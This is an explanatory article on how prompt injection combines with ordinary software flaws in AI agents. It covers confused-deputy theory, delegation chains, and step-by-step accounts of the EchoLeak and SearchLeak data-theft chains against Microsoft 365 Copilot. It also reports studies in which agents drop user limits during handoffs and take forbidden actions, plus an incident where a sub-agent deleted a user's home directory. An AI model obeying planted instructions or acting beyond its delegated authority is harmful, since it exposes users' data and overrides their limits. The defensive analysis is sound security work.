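# How weaknesses in AI models combine with ordinary software flaws in agent systems

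## Agents, tools and the two kinds of flaw

An AI agent is a language model that chooses and calls tools to carry out a task. A tool is any program, service or interface the agent uses to read or change something outside the model, such as a mailbox, a folder of files, a database or a command line.

Two kinds of flaw make agent systems insecure. A model-level weakness lets someone make the model misbehave through its input, even when the surrounding code has no bugs. An ordinary software flaw is a defect in conventional code, configuration or permissions. Attackers can combine the two. They can manipulate the model with text, then use a defect in a tool to steal data or run code on someone's machine. They can also exploit a software defect first to get their text into the model's input.

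### The agent loop

A language model by itself only produces text. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that turns a model into an agent as six steps, two of them optional. The model receives a system prompt, which the developer wrote, and a user prompt, which states the task. It may then draw on documents from a database, and it may write out reasoning about what to do next. Next, it generates a tool call, which is text that names a tool and the values to pass to it. An ordinary program reads this text and runs the tool. The result goes into the context, the running record of everything the model has to work from, and the loop begins again.

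When an agent opens a mailbox or deletes a file, the model only writes the request. Ordinary code with ordinary permissions carries it out, which is why a weakness in the model can so easily combine with a defect in the code.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic system partly as one that people check on far less often than it acts. A reader can usually catch a chatbot's false statement and ignore it, but an agent may act on the same error, for example by sending a payment, before anyone checks.

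Everything in the context reaches the model as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments in which language models process text. Wang and colleagues sort this material by how far a designer can trust it. Most researchers trust the two prompts. Tool results are untrusted because they come from an environment the agent does not fully control, and background databases and training data fall somewhere between. Developers put separators between these parts, but the model still processes them all as one sequence, and a stranger can write text that imitates the developer's. As of September 2026, Syed and colleagues still describe the inability to reliably tell trusted instructions from untrusted text as a basic weakness of current models.

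### Prompt injection and jailbreaking

Prompt injection exploits that weakness. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types instructions meant to override the developer's. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in content that the agent will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them. The user is then the victim and may not notice the attack. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) dates the direct form to September 2022 and the indirect form to 2023. It also notes that the indirect form scales without further effort, since one poisoned page can affect every user whose application retrieves it.

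Jailbreaking differs from prompt injection, though people often use the words interchangeably. It means getting a model to do what its developers trained or instructed it to refuse. Brodt and colleagues acknowledge that the line between the two is often blurred, and one message can do both. The distinction still matters for agents. A planted instruction to forward an email needs no jailbreak, because a mail assistant is supposed to forward email. Training a model to refuse harmful requests gives little protection against a request that would be harmless if the right person had made it.

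### The comparison with SQL injection

Prompt injection is named after code injection, an older and very well understood flaw. In code injection, a program pastes outside text into a command and passes the result to an interpreter, which runs the pasted text along with the rest. SQL injection is the version that affects databases, which programs query using the language SQL. For example, a website builds a query of the form "find the customer named ..." and pastes in whatever the visitor typed. If the visitor types a fragment of SQL instead of a name, the database executes it.

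Prepared statements, also known as parameterised queries, reliably fix this flaw. The program sends the database a query with a blank in it, and sends the visitor's text separately as the value for the blank. The database parses the command before filling in the blank, so it treats the text only as a name, whatever the text contains.

Prompt injection has no such fix. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), a post by David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains why. His example is a recruiter's system that puts the instruction "score this CV" and the candidate's CV into one prompt. If the candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, the model may comply. A database handles commands and values differently, so an engineer can enforce the difference. A language model has no built-in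 distinction between instructions and data; he writes that "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can train models to favour the real instructions, mark the data as data, or run detectors over it. These measures make a successful attack less likely, but David C warns buyers against any product that claims to stop prompt injection outright.

He concludes that there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever mitigate prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection. He is right to hedge, because he argues from how today's models work, and future models may not share the fault. Even so, a better model might not be enough. Wang and colleagues point to tasks in which the agent is supposed to follow instructions it finds, for instance in a configuration file. A prepared statement works because the programmer knows in advance which part is only data. When someone asks an agent to set up a project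 "as the instructions in the folder describe", the folder's contents are partly data and partly instructions, and no marking scheme can change that without making the task impossible. According to Wang and colleagues, many defences do well on existing tests because they suppress this kind of input and the tests seldom include tasks that need it.

Brodt and colleagues argue instead that the comparison understates the damage. They say SQL injection mostly stays within the database, while an injected prompt can reach whatever the application's permissions and tools allow. This slightly overstates the contrast, since David C notes that SQL injection can sometimes let an attacker run code as the database server. Their stronger point is that prompt injection is less predictable. A SQL fragment does the same thing each time, but a planted instruction may work on one run and fail on the next, so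 a single failed test shows rather little.

### Two more ordinary flaws

Server-side request forgery (SSRF) affects programs that fetch web addresses for users, for example to show a preview of a link. If the program does not check the address, an outsider can make it fetch one that only machines inside the company's network can reach. An internal administration page, for instance, may have no password because the company assumed outsiders could not reach it. The server returns the page because the request comes from inside the network.

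A credential is a password, key or token that shows a service what its holder may do. It is over-broad when it permits more than the job needs, which involves no faulty code. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance with five other national agencies including the NCSC, gives two examples: a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings, and an email assistant with write access to any inbox. Organisations grant such permissions at the design stage for convenience and then forget them.

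All of these flaws occur in agent systems. *SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, cites a study that found 19 flaws that let an attacker run code remotely, across 11 frameworks for building language-model applications. The survey calls the result a "hybrid attack surface".

### Trust zones, boundaries and privilege

Security engineers divide a system into trust zones, each a part of the system whose data and components have the same level of trust and authority. A trust boundary is the line between two zones, and anything that crosses it should be checked. For example, a visitor's web browser and a company's database belong to different zones, as do a stranger's email and the inbox owner's instructions.

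Dehghantanha identifies two critical boundaries in an agent. The first is where outside content enters the context, and designers should treat that content as hostile. The second is where the model's output reaches a tool. Dehghantanha describes the model at this point as an "untrusted code generator" whose every request needs validation before anything runs. The model sits between the two boundaries, so the content that enters at the first affects the requests that leave at the second. Engineers can put checks around the model but not inside it, because text from the developer, the user and outside sources is all in the same context.

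A privilege is permission to do a particular thing, such as reading a folder or sending mail in someone's name. The principle of least privilege holds that each component should have only the privileges its task requires. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that the NCSC applies this to agents by recommending the minimum access they need, for the shortest time required. The agency's interim advice, summarised in August in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026), is to give every agent its own identity and to count its keys, access grants and logged-in sessions as part of its "blast radius", meaning everything that a failure could affect. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn about systems that check permissions only once, at start-up, because an attacker who arrives later can still use the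 old approval.

David C relays a stricter rule from an online exchange between the programmer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The rule is attractively simple, but it limits what an agent can do. A mail assistant reads strangers' messages all day, and under this rule it could do very little for its owner while reading them.

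### One errand, eight crossings

In an invented example, an office manager named Petra has a mail assistant that can search her mailbox, open web links and write to her calendar. The assistant runs on a server inside the company's network. Petra asks it to find out when the new printer is coming and put the date in her calendar. The supplier's email does not give the date, but it links to a delivery page that does.

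| Crossing | What happens | What could fail there |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Petra to model | Her request joins the developer's instructions in the context | A hostile user could attempt direct injection or a jailbreak |
| 2. Model to mail tool | The model writes a search request, and a program runs it | Code injection, if the tool pastes the search words into a command |
| 3. Mail tool to mail server | The tool presents its token | An over-broad credential, if the token opens other people's mailboxes |
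| 4. Supplier to model | The supplier's message enters the context | Indirect prompt injection |
| 5. Model to web tool to network | The tool requests the address from the message | SSRF, if the tool accepts internal addresses |
| 6. Web page to model | The page's text enters the context | Indirect prompt injection again |
| 7. Model to calendar | The calendar tool writes an entry | An outsider's text becomes a record that colleagues and other programs trust |
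| 8. Model to Petra | The assistant reports the date | A false answer that she has no reason to doubt |

Nothing goes wrong in this example, and the printer comes on Thursday at ten, as the calendar shows. But an outsider chose the address at crossing 5, and the request for it came from inside the company's network. Petra approved neither the address nor the request, and the assistant could not have done the errand any other way.

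### Flaws one at a time

The security profession has a good system for recording ordinary software flaws one at a time. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a public list that gives each disclosed flaw its own identifier. The research organisation MITRE has run it since 1999, and *CVE* (Rijo, 2026) traces its growth from 321 entries that year to more than 300,000. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the number of new entries in 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November. Some entries cover several flaws, but the September *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (CVE Program, 2026) record a plan by the board that oversees the list to make "one vulnerability per identifier" a requirement instead of a recommendation. Separate entries make sense for people who have to find and patch flaws.

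A second system, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), rates how severe a flaw is on a scale from 0 to 10. In its current version, a score below 4 is low, 4.0 to 6.9 is medium, 7.0 to 8.9 is high, and 9.0 or above is critical. The US government's National Vulnerability Database publishes many of these scores, and its *Vulnerability Metrics* page states that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". The database rates only a flaw's innate characteristics, not the circumstances of the organisation that runs the software. A web tool that accepts internal addresses would get the same base score whether or not a language model that had read email from strangers was choosing the addresses.

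The *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023), published by FIRST, the non-profit that owns the standard, has a short passage on chaining flaws, offered as guidance and not as a formal metric. In its example, one flaw gives full control of a machine but requires an account on it, and scores 8.5 by itself. Another lets a remote attacker with no account run code there, but has low impact and needs some action from a local user. An analyst may rate the pair as one attack that combines the easy access of the second flaw with the full control of the first. This is a reasonable way to score a known chain, but the guide leaves it to the analyst to find the chain. It also tells analysts to count only the outcome they are confident an attacker can reach. If a flaw reveals an administrator's password and nobody knows of a place to use it, the assessment counts only the disclosure of the password.

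Suppose two reviewers examine Petra's assistant. The first tests the model and finds that text in an email can sometimes steer its requests, but rates this as minor because the worst result in testing was a silly summary. The second finds that the web tool accepts internal addresses, and also rates this as minor because only the assistant can call the tool. Each rating is fair for the part reviewed, but together the two flaws may let anyone who can email Petra read pages on the company's internal network. How can an analysis find such combinations when each part looks harmless enough to leave alone?

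## The manipulated model as a confused deputy

Petra's assistant can reach the company's internal network, and a stranger's email can influence it. This makes it a pivot, a component that an attacker can influence from one trust zone and that then acts in another. Its requests carry the assistant's credentials, no matter who wrote the text that led to them. An assistant misused this way is a confused deputy, security engineers' long-standing term for a program with legitimate authority that someone without that authority induces to act for them.

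### Hardy's compiler

The name comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells "a nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also wrote usage statistics to a file in its own directory, so the operators had given it a licence to write to any file there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for debugging output. The compiler's licence covered that file, so the operating system allowed the write, which destroyed the billing records.

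Hardy rejects the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse to write to other directories, but users had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse the name of the billing file, but then someone would have to change the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until the operators added the licence. To notice the flaw, a reviewer would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

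According to Hardy, the compiler went wrong because it had authority from two sources, the user and the licence, and could not state which one it was using for a given write. His colleagues added a command for switching between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two sources of authority. He preferred to replace file names with unforgeable references, which he calls capabilities. A capability both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. The user gives the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user who may not write to the billing file has no capability for it to give.

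### The formal condition

Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, reduces the story to four conditions. Let U be the requester, D the deputy and (o, r) the privilege of performing operation o on resource r. A confused deputy occurs when:

1. U does not hold (o, r).
2. D holds (o, r).
3. U sends D a request.
4. As a consequence of the request, D performs (o, r).

At Tymshare, U was the user, D was the compiler, and the privilege was (write, billing file). The operating system tested only the second condition. The fourth condition is about causes, which a list of permissions doesn't record.

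Read literally, the four conditions also cover the compiler's harmless writes to its statistics file. No user had permission to write to that file, yet every user who ran the compiler caused a write to it. Gallo deals with this by letting a requester's privileges include operations the requester is entitled to cause, as well as those the requester may perform directly. This fixes the definition, but someone then has to decide what each requester is entitled to cause, which was manageable for a compiler but is much harder for an agent that takes open-ended requests in ordinary language.

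### The salary request and the planted email

Recent papers differ on who U is. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term "confused deputy" for cases in which a logged-in user asks for something that user isn't allowed to have. In its example, an employee asks a company's agent for everyone's salaries. The employee has no access to the personnel database, but the agent does, because it also performs administrative tasks. If the agent runs the query, it is a confused deputy.

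*Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) also uses the term "confused deputy" for an agent that pursues an attacker's goal because of planted content. In this case, the request comes from text that has no authority in the system. Siu and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection. In their example, an agent summarising customer emails reads one with an instruction to send all the customer data to an outside address.

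Both examples meet Gallo's conditions if U in the email example is the person who wrote the email. An engineer might instead treat the agent's user as U, since that is who logged in. The first condition then fails, because the user may well have permission to read customer data and send mail. An ordinary permission check also tests the user's permissions instead of the email writer's, so the planted email gets past it.

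| Check before the agent acts | Salary request | Planted email |
|---|---|---|
| Has the user logged in? | Passes | Passes |
| May this user reach this resource? | Stopped | Passes, if the user may read the data and send mail |
| Did the instruction come from someone entitled to give one? | Passes, since the employee gave it | Stopped |
| Does the action serve the user's task? | Passes, since the query is the task | Stopped, since summarising does not require sending data out |
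| Has the operator approved this recipient? | Does not apply | Stopped, unless the attacker's address is on the list |

The check that stops the salary request is decades old and reliable. Two of the checks that stop the planted email depend on knowing which text caused an action and what the user wanted. Siu and colleagues define ideal functions that would provide this information, but acknowledge that real systems may only approximate them.

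Checking only the source of an instruction is also too strict, since some tasks require an agent to follow outside instructions, such as the oven temperature in an online recipe. Siu and colleagues therefore count an instruction as an injection only if it comes from an unauthenticated source and the resulting action does not serve the task.

Another of their examples shows how a violation can pass this combined test. A user asks a cooking assistant to order ingredients, and text on the recipe site specifies which payment card to use. Paying serves the task, but the choice of card came from the website. Siu and colleagues call this a violation of source authorization. However, their final formula allows an unauthenticated source whenever the action serves the task, so only their separate rule about which sources may influence which resources could block the payment. The example matters because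 an attacker often needs to control only one value in an otherwise proper request.

David C relays a rule that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. Under this rule, the planted email can be handled like the salary request, because the email's author becomes the requester and the old permission check works again. MITRE's *Unintended Proxy or Intermediary ('Confused Deputy')*, an entry in a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, is broad enough to cover both examples. It describes a product that forwards a request without sufficiently preserving the request's origin, so that the request appears to come from the product itself.

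### What changes when the deputy is a language model

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, list three differences from the operating-system case.

A language model differs from Tymshare's compiler in that its decisions are probabilistic and depend on the prompt. The compiler treated the name of the billing file the same way every time, so a test could expose the fault and a repair would hold. David C doubts that prompt injection will ever have such a repair, and he calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". He advises designers to judge the impact of an injection by asking what an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

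Authority is also spread over more parties. The user supplies the task, and the operator supplies the credentials. An agent called an orchestrator may divide the work among sub-agents, and an outside service accepts or refuses the call. That service often receives a credential that identifies the software but not the user it is working for.

Finally, the hostile request arrives as content. The Tymshare user typed a file name into a place meant for file names, whereas an attacker can put a request to the agent in the text of an ordinary email. Surapani and colleagues describe this with two graphs. One records who holds authority and who passed it to whom, and the other records where information came from and where it can go. A mailbox belongs to both, since the agent needs authority to open it and then reads whatever strangers have written there. Text enters along the information graph and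 affects the choice of a tool call, which then runs with authority from the other graph. The model thus carries influence between trust zones even though neither graph by itself contains a forbidden step.

Hardy's references would help with some of this. Gallo argues that they rule out the classical confused deputy within a single step, because a program cannot apply its authority to a target for which it holds no reference. Surapani and colleagues found no framework that enforces the use of such references all the way from the user to the tool. The references would also need to be narrow, because an agent that holds one to the customer records and another to an unrestricted mail tool can still follow a stranger's instruction to email the records.

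### An invoice and a lost limit

Surapani and colleagues trace a confused deputy through an agent system in six steps:

1. A user authorises an orchestrator to summarise the invoices in an inbox.
2. The orchestrator reads a message that contains untrusted text.
3. The text asks for a side effect, such as a payment.
4. The orchestrator hands this request to a finance sub-agent and does not pass on the read-only limit.
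5. The payment tool receives a valid credential and makes the payment.
6. The payment service confirms the caller's identity, but cannot determine that a stranger's text led the orchestrator beyond what the user had delegated.

The limit is lost at step 4, but it was weak from the start because "Summarise the invoices" implies read-only access without stating it in a form that software can check. Surapani and colleagues call the missing record an "authorization envelope". It would list the permitted operations, objects and recipients, the time window, and how far anyone may delegate the task. Without one, the sub-agent depends on the orchestrator's account of what the user wanted.

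The finance sub-agent is also a confused deputy. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term for this exchange, in which an agent that lacks a permission asks one that has it to act, and the second accepts the request as legitimate. It attributes the weakness to the fact that developers do not generally train models to question the authority of whoever prompts them. It also describes a variant in which the first agent launches a new agent that has the permission.

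Gallo's remedy is a rule that authority may never grow along a chain. If Cᵢ is the set of privileges available at step i, then Cᵢ₊₁ must be a subset of Cᵢ, so no step can use a privilege absent from C₀, the set the user granted. In the invoice example, C₀ contains only (read, inbox), so the payment fails at any step that attempts it. The proof takes one line, but it is hard to build a system in which nobody can forge the links of the chain, and Gallo leaves that to a companion design.

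The rule also gives less protection when the user grants the agent more privileges. If the user had asked the agent to pay the invoices instead of summarising them, C₀ would have included payments, and a planted change of payee could have satisfied the rule unless the privilege named the payee.

Agents can also keep authority they no longer need, as when a sub-agent still holds a working token after the user has cancelled the task (*DelegateGuard*, 2026). The same paper describes sub-agents that create delegates with broader access than their own, which Gallo's rule would forbid.

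### Losing limits without an attacker

Step 3 of the invoice example requires an attacker, but step 4 can happen without one. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) calls this constraint drift, in which safety limits lose practical force as agents delegate, communicate and use tools. One of its examples is read access that turns into write authority in practice.

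In *MasDrift*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens without an attacker. They wrote 600 office tasks in fields such as finance, healthcare and law. Each task requires some preparation, and certain actions need the user's approval. For example, an agent might have to draft a referral letter while also having access to the tool that faxes it. They tested single agents, networks of equal agents, and hierarchies in which supervisors pass work down to the agents that hold the tools.

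Averaged over five models, single agents carried out a reserved action in 0.4% of tasks, peer networks in 0.7%, and hierarchies in 11.7%. Hierarchies also completed more of the tasks, 97.1% compared with roughly 86%. The rate of reserved actions was 2.7% with one level of supervision and 19.8% with three. Peer networks with as many working agents as the deepest hierarchy stayed below 1%, so the number of agents does not explain the higher rates.

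More than seven in ten losses of the user's limit occurred at the first handoff, however deep the hierarchy was. Extra levels did not make agents lose the limit more often, but they gave agents more opportunities to act after losing it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol lost the limit in 44.7% of runs, more than any other model, yet had the lowest rate of unauthorised actions because the Sol agents at the bottom of the hierarchy mostly held back anyway. When Xu and colleagues kept Sol as the lead but gave the tools to a cheaper model, GPT-5.4 Nano, the rate of unauthorised actions in hierarchies rose from 1.0% to 24.9%. Pairing a strong lead with cheaper workers is a natural way to save money, but testing Sol by itself would not have predicted this increase.

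The tasks were synthetic, and depth alone may not be responsible because the deeper hierarchies also had more handoffs and tool calls. Xu and colleagues also describe a real incident from July 2026. A user asked a coding agent running Sol to clean up one project directory, and a sub-agent deleted most of the user's home directory. OpenAI confirmed the incident and traced it to an agent with full file-system access, which the user's request had not authorised.

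*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a limit can remain in the text an agent reads and still fail to constrain the agent. In one example, a reviewer notes that a summary for a vendor must not go out without security approval. The handoff mentions the approval but describes it as a formality to complete later. The next agent acknowledges that approval is missing, but still asks to send the summary.

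Sun and colleagues ran 1,296 such episodes, and the reviewer correctly identified the obstacle in all of them. When they passed the reviewer's finding on directly, no agent chose a forbidden action. When the handoff left the problem for someone else to resolve, agents chose one in 60.8% of episodes. Repeated compression weakened or removed the requirement in 97.2% of handoffs, though only 31.9% of those episodes ended in a forbidden action. In a separate set, agents working from damaged handoffs chose forbidden actions 81.2% of the time. Restoring the label that told them to stop cut this to zero, but restoring only the description of the missing approval still left it at 73.4%. These rates are probably higher than they would be in an ordinary deployment, because Sun and colleagues told the agents to treat the handoff as authoritative and not to treat mere caveats as obstacles.

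Xu and colleagues tested Gallo's rule, under which each agent passes on a policy that the next may narrow but never widen. It stopped every unauthorised action, but the delegating agents could not foresee what later work would need and made the policies far too narrow. The narrowed policies blocked up to 54.5% of the tool calls that the tasks required, and completion fell by as much as 36.3 percentage points. Comparing each call with the user's original request worked much better. It reduced unauthorised actions for every model and lowered completion by only 1.6 points overall, though some unauthorised actions remained, in tests that automatically approved every request for confirmation. Gallo's rule is sound, but it has to start from a good statement of the user's limit, and agents several handoffs away are badly placed to write one.

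None of these experiments included an attacker. Xu and colleagues leave open how planted instructions would interact with limits that are already weakening, though such instructions are unlikely to strengthen those limits.

### The pivot and its neighbours

Writers on agent security often use "pivot" alongside "privilege escalation", "lateral movement" and "collusion". The terms describe different things, though one attack can involve all four. Suppose a stranger's email leads Petra's assistant to forward her mail to an outside address. The assistant is a pivot, because the stranger influenced it from outside and it acted inside her mailbox. It is also a confused deputy. A server on which an intruder runs their own code can be a pivot too, but it isn't a confused deputy, because the intruder controls it.

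Privilege escalation traditionally means gaining access beyond what one was granted. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, follow the usual division between vertical escalation, which gains an administrator's powers, and horizontal escalation, which gains access to another user's resources. Petra's assistant gained no new permission, since its token always allowed it to send her mail. But Ji and colleagues define escalation for agents as any action outside the minimum needed for the user's request, which includes the forwarding. Their definition is useful because it covers several kinds of attack. However, they acknowledge that the minimum set of actions is usually not known in advance, and readers can no longer tell from the term whether any permission changed. They also assume that agents escalate only when hostile input prompts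 them, which the results of Xu and colleagues contradict.

Lateral movement is an intruder's progress from one machine or account to others in the same network, possibly through several pivots. Surapani and colleagues cite an experiment in which a planted instruction copied itself from one agent to the next like a worm. In this way, a compromised agent low in the hierarchy could use the authority of the agents above and beside it, while every message between them still passed authentication.

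In collusion, two components combine their permissions to do something neither could do alone. In an Android example from Ji and colleagues, one app can read mail credentials, another can reach the internet, and together they send the credentials out. They contrast this with an app that has no location permission but gets the user's location through the phone's settings app. The settings app is a confused deputy rather than a colluder because it is not working for the attacker. Private data can leak between agents without collusion too, if planted text leads one honest agent to pass the data to another that can reach the internet.

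### Access to a tool is not permission for every use of it

If no one can guarantee what a model will request, security depends heavily on the code that receives the request. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) examined what that code does by default. A capability gate determines which tools an agent has, such as one for issuing refunds, while authorization determines whether a particular refund, of this amount to this account, may go ahead. (A capability here is something the agent can do, not one of Hardy's references.) Frameworks often also check that a request is well formed, but a refund request with an attacker's account number can pass that check.

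Mellafe Zuvic read specific versions of the public source code of three widely available stacks for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payment company's services. The purpose was to find out whether, before a call requested by the model runs, a fixed rule checks the actual values and blocks the call if anything is wrong. All three stacks control which tools the agent has, but none has such a check by default. LangChain looks up the tool by name, usually checks the form of the input, and runs the tool. Developers who want human approval have to add that step themselves. The Stripe toolkit can restrict the types of action and the scope of the key, but within those limits it forwards whatever amount and customer the model supplies.

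Mellafe Zuvic demonstrated the gap by giving LangChain a fixed request to redirect a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. The request stood in for the output of a manipulated model, and LangChain's default code carried it out against a simulated payment system. The test shows how the framework handles such a request, but doesn't measure how often models make one.

A companion benchmark addresses that question by counting the unauthorised calls that models attempt in a sandbox, where the calls have no effect. The 12 cheaper models attempted one in 60.3% of trials on average, compared with 18.9% for the 15 flagship models. Individual results ranged from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which made no attempts, to GPT-4o mini, which made one in every trial. The framing of the planted request also made a large difference. Mistral Large attempted the dangerous action in 2.7% of trials when the request was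 crude, and in 45.9% when it appeared to be part of the user's task. The benchmark uses one author's attacks in single-turn scenarios, so the exact rates may not carry over to other settings.

Mellafe Zuvic also built a control called ScopeGate, which sits between the model and the tools. It checks that the operator's policy covers the tool, that restricted values are on approved lists, that payments are below a ceiling, and that any call that must not be repeated carries a key to prevent repetition. It refuses any call that fails a check. The model must not be able to influence the policy, because a manipulated model could then add the attacker's account to the approved list.

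ScopeGate refused all 48 prepared attempts to bypass it. It also refused all 29 unauthorised calls from an attacking model that received the reasons for each refusal and could try again, and it wrongly refused none of ten legitimate calls. The sample of legitimate calls is small, and the same person designed the control and the tests. Because of an ordinary software flaw, an early version let through a payment whose amount was the special value "not a number", which the comparison with the ceiling did not catch. Testing found the mistake, but it shows that the code around a model needs the same scrutiny as any other code.

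Dantuluri and Sundi reached a similar conclusion about a partly different set of systems. They tested LangGraph, inspected the code of two other frameworks, CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the authorization rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. None of the three frameworks had built-in limits on what a hijacked agent could do with its tools, and MCP had partial ones. Dantuluri and Sundi work for a company that sells a product for limiting agents in this way, but Mellafe Zuvic's audit of LangGraph supports their finding about that framework.

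Mellafe Zuvic does not claim that any of the three stacks deserves a CVE entry. Their designers made a defensible choice to leave authorization to whoever builds the application. But if the builder assumes that the framework handles authorization, the application becomes a confused deputy even though every component works as documented.

Approved lists work well for payouts because a merchant knows its own accounts in advance. Petra's assistant, however, has to open a delivery page that her company didn't know about until the supplier's email arrived. The company could still fix the flaw in her web tool by blocking requests to internal addresses, but that would not help the assistant judge which outside addresses are safe to open.

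## Documented attacks that combine model and software flaws

Petra's assistant is fictional, but researchers have found both of its flaws in a widely used office assistant. The real assistant followed instructions planted in text it read, and it had a service that would fetch any address. In most published cases, the attacker manipulates the model first, but in a smaller group, the attacker first uses a software or hardware fault to get past the protections around the model.

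Almost all of these cases come from researchers who were looking for flaws, and many published only after the vendor had fixed them. The cases are good evidence of what could go wrong in a particular product, but they provide little evidence about how often real attackers succeed.

### EchoLeak: one email and a helpful relay

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their organisation's emails, files and chats. Only employees can query it, but anyone can email an employee, and Copilot may retrieve that email when answering a later question. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, Aim Security's research department, found that an attacker could steal data by sending such an email. They named the attack EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711).

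*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the discoverers' account of an attack on Copilot. An outsider emails instructions to an employee. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, Copilot retrieves the email along with internal material. The model follows the instructions and puts private details into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's browser requests the image automatically, and a Microsoft Teams service relays the request, including the private details, to the outsider's server. Researchers call this a zero-click attack because the employee doesn't click anything.

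Two ordinary software flaws helped the data leak. The filter that should have removed outside addresses from Copilot's answers missed some of them. The page's Content Security Policy, which tells the browser which sites it may load images from, also allowed the Teams service, even though that service would fetch outside addresses on request. In the academic case study *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) class this second flaw as server-side request forgery, the same type as the flaw in Petra's web tool.

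Several controls failed in turn, and they would not all have been equally useful if they had worked:

| Control | Its job | If it had worked |
|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | Keep emails with planted instructions away from the model | The attack would have ended at the inbox |
| Address filter | Remove outside links and images from answers | The known routes out would have closed |
| Content Security Policy | Stop the browser from loading images through unapproved routes | The employee would have had to click a link |
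| Source references | Show which documents Copilot used | The data would still have left, but the employee might have noticed the odd email |

Reddy and Gujral add that Copilot's design was itself a weakness because it put a stranger's email in the same context as the company's own documents.

The attack depended on the injection, but Microsoft had already tried to block injections with the classifier, and nobody knows how to make such a block complete. The ordinary flaws were easier to repair, though an attacker could find a substitute for each. Before Aim Labs found the Teams service, it had built one version of the attack that needed the employee to click a link and another that used SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, and needed the employee to accept an invitation. Removing only the Teams relay would have turned a zero-click attack into one that needed the victim to act.

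Microsoft fixed the problem on its own servers in May 2025, before the public disclosure in June. Microsoft said nobody had exploited it, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Outsiders cannot easily check this because the relevant logs belong to Microsoft and its customers.

The discoverers' own pages conflict on whether customers could have protected themselves. Ravia knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented the attack, but according to Aim Security's *EchoLeak* page, organisations can configure Copilot to ignore outside email. Ravia's statement may predate the setting, since Reddy and Gujral mention reports that Microsoft's patches introduced options of this kind. With the setting on, Copilot can't help with messages from customers and suppliers.

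### SearchLeak: the same exit a year later

Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes another chain in Microsoft 365 Copilot, this time in its enterprise search page. The attack begins with a link to a genuine Microsoft address that includes text for the search box. As soon as an employee clicked the link, Copilot treated that text as a prompt, so the attacker could make it search the employee's mailbox, calendar and files.

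The other two flaws were familiar from web security. One was a race condition, in which the outcome depends on which of two processes finishes first. Copilot made images in its answers harmless once an answer was complete, but the browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so the browser could send a request before the protection took effect. The other was server-side request forgery in Bing. The Content Security Policy allowed images from Bing, and one of Bing's services would fetch an outside address on request.

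Varonis points out that each flaw might have seemed manageable alone, and that the chain it built needed all three. But Bing, which served as the relay in SearchLeak as Teams had in EchoLeak, was already on the list of approved sites that Ravia published in 2025. Fixing one relay gives little lasting protection if sites are still approved without checking whether they will fetch content at anyone's request.

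SearchLeak's injection arrived in the place meant for the employee's own query, whereas EchoLeak's arrived in an email. A model that could perfectly separate instructions from data would have ignored the attacker's instructions in the email, but it would probably have obeyed those in SearchLeak, because the application presented them as the employee's request. Changing the application, for example to wait for the employee to confirm the query, would have stopped SearchLeak without any improvement in the model.

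A successful attack could have exposed emails, security codes, meeting notes and salary files. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the official record for CVE-2026-42824, lists no exploitation and says the flaw has been fixed with no action needed from customers. Microsoft labels the flaw critical but gives it a CVSS base score of 6.5, in the medium band. Aim told SC Media that EchoLeak, which needed no click, scored 9.3.

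The public record for SearchLeak assigns the whole chain to one category, command injection, and mentions neither the race condition nor Bing. An engineer who searched the public list for request forgery would not learn from this entry that data could leave through an approved image site. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) records another, later Varonis finding that began with a crafted link. Microsoft patched the flaw in August.

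### Coding agents and the list of safe commands

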